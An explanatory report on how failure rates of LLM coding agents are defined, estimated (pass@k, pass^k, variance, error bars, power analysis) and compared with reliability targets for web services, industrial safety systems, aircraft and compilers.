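# How often language models fail at programming tasks, compared with conventional software

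## What counts as a failure, and how failure rates are expressed

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and edits source code to satisfy it. It is built around a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. Coding agents already do a good deal of everyday programming. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 code changes that five leading agents proposed to about 61,000 code repositories within six months.

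How often coding agents fail at simple and complex tasks depends on what counts as a failure and what the failures are divided by. These choices also affect measurements of how much the result varies when an agent attempts the same task twice, and comparisons with the conventional software that programmers also rely on, such as test runners, databases, web services, and compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Engineers have spent decades working out how to state and measure how often conventional software fails.

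### What a coding agent does

A language model only produces text. A second program, the harness (some papers call it a scaffold), turns that text into actions, and together they make up the agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message. To fix a typical bug, the agent might run a failing test to confirm the problem, open the relevant files, change some lines and run the test again.

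The harness affects the result more than this outline suggests. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job approaches that limit, the harness gives the model a shorter version of the history to work from. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the score of Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 on one set of bug-fixing tasks rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. Harnesses also change quickly: the five projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and at least one of them, Qwen Code, can update itself automatically. A failure rate therefore applies only to a particular model in a particular version of a harness, and a user who sees an agent get worse cannot conclude that the model has changed.

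A task is one unit of work with a stated goal and a way to decide whether the agent met it. A run is one independent attempt at a task from the same starting state. The grader decides the outcome, and can be a set of tests, a list of criteria, a human reviewer or another model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same terms, with "trial" for run, and distinguishes what an agent reports from what is true afterwards. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database.

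The tasks range from changing one line to changing many files. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection, consists of 500 past changes, mostly bug fixes, from twelve open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent receives the code from before the fix and the text of the original report, and has to produce a change. The grader then runs tests to check that those that failed because of the bug now pass and that those that already passed still do. One fix that Brand and Denain pick out, in the mathematics library SymPy, changed five lines. Among the larger tasks is one from another collection, Terminal-Bench, which requires building the Linux kernel from its source code.

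### Faults and failures

People use "bug" for both a mistake in the code and the moment when the program misbehaves, but reliability engineers distinguish the two. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, such as a wrong line of code. An error is the wrong internal state that a fault produces, which may or may not reach the user. For example, a shop's program that miscalculates the discount on orders placed on 29 February contains a fault all year, but the fault is dormant on other days, and the program fails only when someone places an order on that date.

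Faults can stay dormant for a very long time. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces figures that Adams compiled in 1984 from problem reports on large IBM systems. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. The most active faults, around 1% of the total or fewer, would each cause a failure about every 19 months.

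Littlewood also explains why engineers use probabilities for software. A conventional program that has failed on one exact input will fail on it again until someone removes the fault, though in practice the exact conditions can be hard to reproduce. The failures are uncertain because nobody knows which input will arrive next or which untried inputs would expose a fault. A coding agent adds more uncertainty because the model's output varies from run to run, so the same task from the same starting state can succeed once and fail the next time.

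When an agent delivers wrong code, the agent has failed, and the wrong code is a fault that may lie dormant in the program it edited. If the grader's tests do not exercise the fault, the run counts as a success and the user has a silent failure, which is a wrong result with no sign that it is wrong.

Tests can also record a failure when the fault lies in the task or its grading. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets an inadequate specification, and many tasks used to test agents are inadequately specified. Anthropic describes tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests only checked one location. In another case, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking policy that got the customer a better result than the expected one, and the grader recorded a failure. Brand and Denain inspected SWE-bench Verified tasks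 that leading agents could not solve, and estimate that 5% to 10% of the whole collection has flaws like these. Once an agent's recorded failure rate falls to that level, flawed tasks could account for many of the remaining failures.

### The units in use

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by some measure of use, which differs between fields. For a system that acts only on request, the usual rate is failures per request, which safety engineers call the probability of failure on demand. Littlewood gives the example of the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. Flight controls work continuously, so their requirement is expressed as failures per hour, for instance one in a billion flight hours.

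Internet companies usually quote a service's availability, the proportion of time it works, in "nines". Three nines means 99.9% and four means 99.99%. Four nines allow 52.56 minutes of downtime a year, according to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large services. Google mostly measures availability as the share of requests that succeed, because a worldwide service is nearly always up somewhere. On that measure, a service with 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a four-nines target.

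Fault density, the number of known faults per thousand lines of code, describes the code and not its behaviour in use. Research on agents mostly reports the share of tasks failed, which is one minus the average chance that a single run succeeds (pass@1). The related score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Which system looks less reliable can depend on the unit used. If the service in Google's example runs around the clock and uses up its daily allowance of 250 failed requests, it fails once in 10,000 requests, or about ten times an hour. A coding agent that gets 20 tasks in an eight-hour day and fails one has a failure rate 500 times higher per piece of work, but roughly 80 times lower per hour. A fair comparison needs the same unit for both, chosen to suit its purpose. Failures per task are useful to someone deciding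 whether to trust a given result, and failures per hour to someone planning how many people must stand by to deal with them. Even then, neither unit accounts for the difference in work between a request that takes milliseconds and a bug fix that would take an engineer an hour.

Whether a failure rate per use is acceptable depends on how often the system is used. In an industrial safety example from the chip maker Analog Devices, a protective device fails on one demand in ten. If a dangerous situation arises once a year, the device lets through about one accident a decade. If one arises every hour, it lets through an accident about every ten hours. Fault density is even harder to convert into a failure rate. In Adams's data, the most active faults appeared about 3,000 times as often as the rarest, so two programs with equal fault densities may fail at very different rates.

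None of these units measures how bad a failure is. Google contrasts a contacts program that sometimes fails to display a profile picture with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent's average success rate counts a formatting slip the same as a deleted file, and that it can be the same for an agent that always fails the same tasks as for one that fails at random. They therefore measure reliability separately, by how consistent an agent is between runs, how robust it is to changed conditions, how predictable its failures are and how much harm they do.

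### What each added nine means

Success scores make improvements near the top of the scale look small. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points to the score, but it cuts failures from 100 in every 1,000 tasks to 10. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, calls this a tenfold improvement, not a 9% one. Going from 50% to 59% also adds nine points, but would remove fewer than one failure in five. The same arithmetic applies to availability. A table in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) shows that 90% availability allows 36.5 days of downtime a year, and each further nine (99%, 99.9%, and so on) divides that by ten.

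| Success rate or availability | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 36.5 days |
| 99% | 10 | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 52.56 minutes |

Gorman believes, from experience of high-integrity software, that each additional nine of reliability takes as much effort as the last, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same of agents in *New Paper*. Google says that for its own services, one more increment of reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. These are practitioners' judgements, and Google's concerns spare machines and engineers' time, which may be a poor guide to the cost of improving a model.

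### Simple and complex tasks

The share of tasks a model fails depends heavily on which tasks are tested. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000) that software has no universally accepted measure of complexity, so they used size as a rough indicator. Researchers who study agents mostly use three measures of task complexity: the time a skilled person would need, the size of the change, and the number of dependent steps.

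OpenAI asked annotators to estimate how long each SWE-bench task would take a person, using four bands. A fix of under 15 minutes might add a few checks to a function, while one of 15 minutes to an hour is a small change that needs some thought. A task of one to four hours might involve rewriting much of a function or editing several files. Tasks above four hours are obscure problems that need substantial research and more than 100 changed lines. Brand and Denain count 39% of SWE-bench Verified in the shortest band and 52% in the next, with only three tasks above four hours. An overall score on SWE-bench Verified therefore mostly reflects performance on tasks that would take a person an hour or less.

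Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, measure the size of a change by counting lines added and deleted, separate blocks of edits, files and directories. They include measures of how widely a change spreads because earlier research on defects had found that spread predicts trouble more consistently than raw volume.

Steps are dependent when each one uses the results of those before it, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) gives two examples. The agent took 10 steps on an easy fix. It went straight to the faulty file, reproduced the bug with a small test, edited the code, ran the test again and submitted the fix. A medium-difficulty fix took 15 steps because the agent first had to search for the right place and then added tests for unusual cases. The drawback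 of measuring a task by its steps is that the count is available only after a run and can differ from one agent to another.

Fixes that are estimated to take people longer are also larger on average. In SWE-bench Verified, fixes in the shortest time band change an average of 5 lines, those in the next band 14, and those in the band of one to four hours 50. But when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers carry out four of the fixes rated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The sample is tiny, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code, but the result suggests caution with estimated times. The size of a fix can also vary, since one problem can have several solutions. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), people had fixed 13 of the problems by editing several files. The tool Agentless passed the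 tests on 12 of them by editing a single file, though passing the tests does not prove that the smaller edit was complete. Human time is also not always a good guide to difficulty for an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of tasks in operating ordinary computer programs, classes 44.4% of the tasks that people find easy as hard for agents.

The measures of complexity agree in clear cases. A simple task takes a skilled engineer minutes, changes a few lines in one place and needs few steps, while a complex one takes hours or days, changes several files and needs many steps that build on each other. Sources label the tasks in between differently. For example, *OSWorld 2.0* counts a 20-minute task as easy because its limit is half an hour, but the same task is too long for OpenAI's shortest band.

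## Estimating a failure rate from repeated runs

Because a single run of a task either succeeds or fails, it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed at that task. Suppose researchers run an agent m times on each of N tasks. If c of the m runs on a task succeed, c/m estimates the agent's success rate on that task, and the average of c/m over all N tasks estimates pass@1. Researchers can use the same counts to estimate how often at least one of several attempts would succeed, and how often all of them would.

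### The formulas for pass@k and pass^k

The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Chen and colleagues took the measure from Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any passed the tests. Luck has a large effect on the result when there is only one batch of k programs per problem, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and calculated how often a random batch of k would include at least one that passed.

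Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. If c runs succeeded, then m − c failed, and C(m − c, k) of the possible batches contain nothing but failures. All the other batches contain at least one success, so:

pass@k = the average over the N tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k. It counts the batches that contain nothing but successes:

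pass^k = the average over the N tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

For example, if three out of five runs succeed, there are ten possible pairs of runs. One pair consists of two failures and three consist of two successes, so the task counts as 90% in the average for pass@2 and 30% in the one for pass^2. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/m.

With few runs, raising c/m to the power k instead of using the counting formulas overstates pass^k on average. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, its chance of five successes in a row is 32.8%, but this shortcut applied to five runs gives 47.8% on average. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) propose the shortcut with five runs per task in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, which would make an inconsistent agent look steadier than it is. The counting formulas avoid the problem because every batch of k independent runs is a fair sample of k attempts,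 so averaging over all the batches gives an unbiased estimate.

pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a reliable set of tests. Without that, extra attempts help much less. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts and the tests to choose between them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. pass^k suits work in which every attempt counts, such as handling the same kind of refund request for thousands of customers.

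### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves every task 80% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 80%, but their results differ when k, the number of attempts per task, is larger than 1.

| k | Agent A: pass@k and pass^k | Agent B: pass@k | Agent B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 64% |
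| 5 | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 80% | over 99.99% | 10.7% |

Running agent A again is pointless, but its user can learn which tasks not to give it. Agent B will almost certainly solve any task within five attempts, but its user needs a way to recognise a successful attempt and can't rely on it to solve any particular task every time.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had the same chance of success on every task, and about 61% if it always solved the same tasks. So pass^1 alone doesn't show how consistent an agent is.

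### Variation between tasks and within them

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, an average score of 80% always gives a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits this total into two parts. Between-task variance is the variance of the success rate from one task to another. Within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. This product is zero for a task that the agent always or never solves, and largest for one that it solves half the time. All of agent A's variance is between tasks, and all of agent B's is within tasks.

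*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use. It is the between-task variance divided by the total variance, so it is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B. In an example from the paper, two agents both score 73%, but their intraclass correlations are 0.66 and 0.30. The chance that two runs of the same task end differently is twice the within-task variance, which is about 13% for the agent at 0.66 and 28% for the one at 0.30.

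A consistent agent can have a low intraclass correlation. An agent that solves every task 99% of the time has a value of zero, because its success rate does not differ between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that tasks of similar difficulty lower the figure, but they also advise anyone replacing one agent with another to trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. An agent that improved from 80% to 99% on every task would fail that test. The within-task variance, which they also recommend reporting, would show the improvement by falling from 0.16 to about 0.01.

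When each task is run only a few times, the observed success rates differ between tasks partly by luck, so their variance overstates the true between-task variance and needs a correction. Without it, five runs per task of agent B would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.17 instead of zero.

Princeton University's *Methodology* for evaluating agents scores consistency differently. For each task, it divides the variance between runs by p(1 − p), subtracts the result from one and counts anything below zero as zero. When each run can only succeed or fail, a task scores 1 if all its runs agree and practically 0 if even one differs. Nine successes out of ten therefore score no better than five out of ten, and adding runs tends to lower the score.

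### Error bars

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the work that an agent might do. Miller treats them as a random draw from a much larger set and calculates the standard error, which is how much the score would typically change with a different draw. With one run per task, the standard error is √(score × (1 − score) / N), where N is the number of tasks. An agent that scores 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Smaller benchmarks give less precise scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a score of 50% on 164 tasks.

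With m runs per task, the formula becomes:

standard error² = between-task variance / N + within-task variance / (N × m)

More runs reduce only the second term. With 500 tasks, going from one run per task to ten would cut agent B's standard error from 1.8 points to 0.6. Agent A's would stay at 1.8, since repeating a task it always solves or always fails adds no information. Pooling all 5,000 runs as independent evidence would wrongly give 0.6 for agent A as well. Miller warns against this mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula in one part of their paper and the correct one in another.

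Spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks gives a more precise estimate of a single agent's score. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within tasks. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only twelve projects, so simple error bars may be too narrow there too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

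Some researchers try to reduce the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each next piece of text. Miller advises against lowering it just for this purpose. His example is a set of true-or-false questions where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always gives its more likely answer, the within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples. With one run per question, the error stays the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

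### Comparing two agents

If two agents each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.5 points, so a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be luck. A paired comparison is more precise. Both agents attempt the same tasks, and the researcher averages the difference between their results on each one, so tasks that are hard for both no longer add noise. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, and a gap of more than about 3.5 points is unlikely to be luck.

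Many published gaps are smaller than that. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of tasks, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that the variation between runs is typically larger than the task noise that remains. Averaging over several runs can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than a single run could.

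Researchers can work out in advance how many runs they need, which is called power analysis. They choose the smallest difference worth detecting, the risk of a false alarm they will accept (usually 5%) and the chance they want of detecting a real difference (usually 80%). Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give a formula for the number of times each agent must go through the whole benchmark:

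passes per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the difference to be detected, σ is the standard deviation of the score from one pass to the next, and 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With a σ of 1.5 points, the median in the paper's experiments on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a difference of 2 points takes nine passes per agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of passes, so detecting 1 point takes 36, or 18,000 runs per agent on 500 tasks. One pass per agent is enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

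This formula only shows whether one agent is better on those particular 500 tasks. Miller's version also allows for luck in the choice of tasks. Under his assumptions, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 tasks, even if repeated runs of a task always give the same result. With 198 tasks, increasing the runs per task from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but more runs can't bring it below about 6.6.

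### When no run fails

If every run succeeds, the standard error formula gives zero, even though the agent could still fail. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate instead. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. A higher failure rate would very probably have produced at least one failure, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound.

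The table applies it to two examples from the previous section, an agent that gets 20 tasks a day and a web service that gets 2.5 million requests a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Agent | Web service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15 days | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 days | under 2 minutes |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | about 4 years | 17 minutes |

The developer of an agent can shorten the wait by running many copies of it at once, but someone has to pay for the runs and supply the tasks.

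An agent is likely to pass such a test only if its failure rate is well below the limit. An agent that fails 0.05% of the time has half the failure rate that a 0.1% target allows, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. After one failure, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would need about 4,700 runs.

The rule also requires independent runs. Ten successful runs on each of 300 tasks are not 3,000 independent runs, because an agent like A would succeed every time on any task it can solve. Without knowing how much the agent's results vary between runs of the same task, a researcher can count only the 300 tasks, which gives a bound of 1%. For the same reason, a perfect score on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified could not show that the failure rate on new tasks is below 0.6%, however many times the agent repeated them.

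Finally, the grader has to detect the failures. If it misses half of them, the upper bound on the true failure rate doubles. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* credits Feng and colleagues with a way to correct for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

### Testing for very low failure rates

For some safety-critical software, the required failure rate is around one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

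*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argued that no available statistical method could avoid the impractically long testing needed to measure very low failure rates. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

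Engineers can also fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. But the remaining faults would be so rare that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

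Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system.

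Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time is 16 days. The exception does not apply to flight controls, which get ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and the software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To expect a billion failure-free hours with 50% probability, an observer must either have already seen a billion such hours or have started with strong reasons to believe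 the software is that reliable.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasons were available. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should still give the next one a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini argued that even if software were extremely reliable, its makers could not know this until after a great deal of use.

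The conclusion has held up, with some qualifications. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt may now be whether the test equipment and the grader are right. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

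The failure rate of a coding agent that fails several per cent of its tasks is far easier to measure, because a few hundred varied tasks give a useful estimate. A claim that an agent is as reliable as a good web service or a protection system would again be hard to test.

### Whether the test tasks resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of the work the agent will do. Littlewood and Strigini require this for predicting reliability from tests, and note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one setting to another.

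Suppose an agent fails 2% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. On a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are short, its failure rate is 4.8%. For a team whose work is half short and half long, it is 16%. Adding runs would make the 4.8% more precise but no closer to the team's 16%. The team can correct for the different mix of tasks if it knows the failure rate for each kind of task and how often each comes up in its work, but not for kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out.

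The agent also has to stay the same throughout the runs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long period without failures can rule out that possibility. At 20 tasks a day, 3,000 runs would take 150 days. In that time, even the least frequently updated of the agents that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined would go through about 30 releases.

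## Failure rates of conventional software: targets and measurements

Many of the failure rates that engineers quote for conventional software are targets. They state how often a system is allowed to fail, which can differ from how often it does. Some kinds of software have measured rates, but often in different units from the targets. Compilers have neither a common target nor a measured failure rate in ordinary use.

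### Web services

Companies that run large web services usually set a service-level objective, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines as a target level for the reliability of a service. The error budget is the amount of unreliability the target allows. In an example from O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a service with a 99.99% target has an error budget of 0.01%. According to Google's *Availability Table*, a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime a month and a 99.99% target allows 4.32 minutes. Google usually sets its targets for a quarter, over which the same two targets allow 2.16 hours and about 13 minutes.

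The error budget settles a conflict between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who know that every release is a risk. At Google, product managers set the objective for the quarter and a monitoring system measures the result. Developers can release changes while some of the budget remains. Suppose the objective is 99.999% and the service gets 2.5 million requests a day, or about 228 million a quarter. It can then fail about 2,280 requests, and a faulty release that causes 456 failures uses up a fifth of the budget. When the budget runs out, releases stop while engineers work on testing and resilience. Some teams slow down earlier or undo recent releases. All failures count against the budget, even those from network outages that the developers could not have prevented. The scheme depends on the reliability engineers having the authority to stop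 a launch.

Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, argue that most services should aim for 99.99% or 99.999% instead of 100%, because users cannot tell the difference when other things between them and the service fail more often. Google puts the typical error rate of internet providers at 0.01% to 1%. The added revenue from higher reliability also has to cover its cost. If a service earns $1 million, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900. Too much reliability can also cause trouble, because customers start to build systems that depend on the service never stopping. Google Cloud describes deliberately taking some internal services down from time to time to prevent this.

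The right availability target depends on the users. Whole companies rely on Google's office software, so Google might promise 99.9% availability per quarter, with a stricter internal target and contractual penalties for missing the promised one. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it chose a lower target for the site because new features mattered more.

All of these are rates per request or per minute, and they include only the failures that a monitoring system detects. The system can easily count error messages, but it may count a plausible wrong answer as a success, so 99.99% availability does not mean that 99.99% of the answers are correct.

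### Industrial protection systems

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand if the function is rarely needed, or for dangerous failures per hour if it is needed often or works continuously.

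| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Concepts and Requirements* that a continuous function at SIL 2 should fail dangerously less than once in 100 years. Systems that shut down an industrial process are typically at SIL 1 or 2, those that isolate an oil well at SIL 3, and critical railway signalling functions often at SIL 4. The target for the Sizewell B protection system, one failure in a thousand demands, lies on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. These rates include only dangerous failures, such as a valve staying open when it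 should close, and not nuisances such as a valve closing for no reason.

Engineers usually calculate these rates from the failure rates of the parts. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example system with three pressure sensors, a controller and two valves. The controller acts if two of the three sensors agree, and either valve can shut the pipe. Engineers test the system once a year, so a hidden fault lasts six months on average before they find it.

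With the Association's formulas and failure rates, a single valve would fail on about one demand in 105. Two valves that failed independently would both fail on about one demand in 8,000, but the Association assumes that 10% of faults disable both valves at once, which raises the figure to about one in 950. The whole system would fail on one demand in 777. When the Association allows more cautiously for shared faults, and for annual tests that miss some faults, the figure for the same equipment rises to one in 295.

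The controller accounts for only about 0.15% of the failures in the first calculation, but that figure covers only its hardware, not mistakes in its software. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, which reproduces an explanation by the standard's publisher, explains that hardware wears out, and engineers have well-established statistics for how often that happens. Software doesn't wear out, and all its failures come from mistakes in how people specified, built or used it. The standard therefore accepts that engineers can generally demonstrate the numerical targets only for random hardware failures. For software, they assess the developers' methods. Lundteigen and Rausand list several, including formal specifications, restricted programming languages and a careful choice of compiler. The label "SIL 3 software" therefore means that developers used methods considered suitable for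 SIL 3, not that anyone has measured the software's failure rate.

Littlewood applies probabilities to software failures, although some people think statistics cannot describe them. A target of one failure in a thousand demands is modest enough to test directly.

### Aircraft systems

The best-known target for safety-critical systems is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allows less severe failures to happen more often. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a failure that significantly reduces safety margins, and once in 10 million for one that could seriously injure or kill a few people. The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to failures that would kill several people, usually with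 the loss of the aircraft.

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. Checking the combined probability of every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the limit equally among them.

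The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to a single kind of failure, such as losing all control of the aircraft's direction. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, one kind of failure at the limit would happen about once in 330 years. If a hundred kinds of failure were each at the limit, together they would cause an accident about every three years. The FAA says its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

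Meeting the numerical target is also not enough for approval. The FAA requires designers to assume that any single part can fail, and to ensure that such a failure would not be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculation to the contrary is not enough to rule it out. The calculations also leave out the probability of mistakes by pilots and mechanics, which the FAA considers infeasible to estimate.

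The approach to complex software is similar to that in IEC 61508. Such systems can be in too many states to test them all, so manufacturers use development assurance, a process for checking that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The process is stricter when the possible effects of a failure are more severe. Nobody demonstrates by testing that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, because that would take far too long.

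### Bugs in compilers

A compiler can fail visibly, for example by crashing, or silently, by producing machine code that behaves wrongly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for both kinds of failure with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs.

Nobody knows in advance what a random program should output, so Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Every Csmith program ends by printing a checksum calculated from the final values of its variables. If the program compiled by one compiler prints a different checksum from the rest, that compiler is probably at fault.

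This method works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as arithmetic that exceeds the largest value a signed integer can hold. In 52 other cases, it allows any of several behaviours. Two correct compilers could therefore produce different results from a program that relies on these operations. Csmith avoids this by analysing the code as it generates it, discarding unsafe fragments and adding run-time checks.

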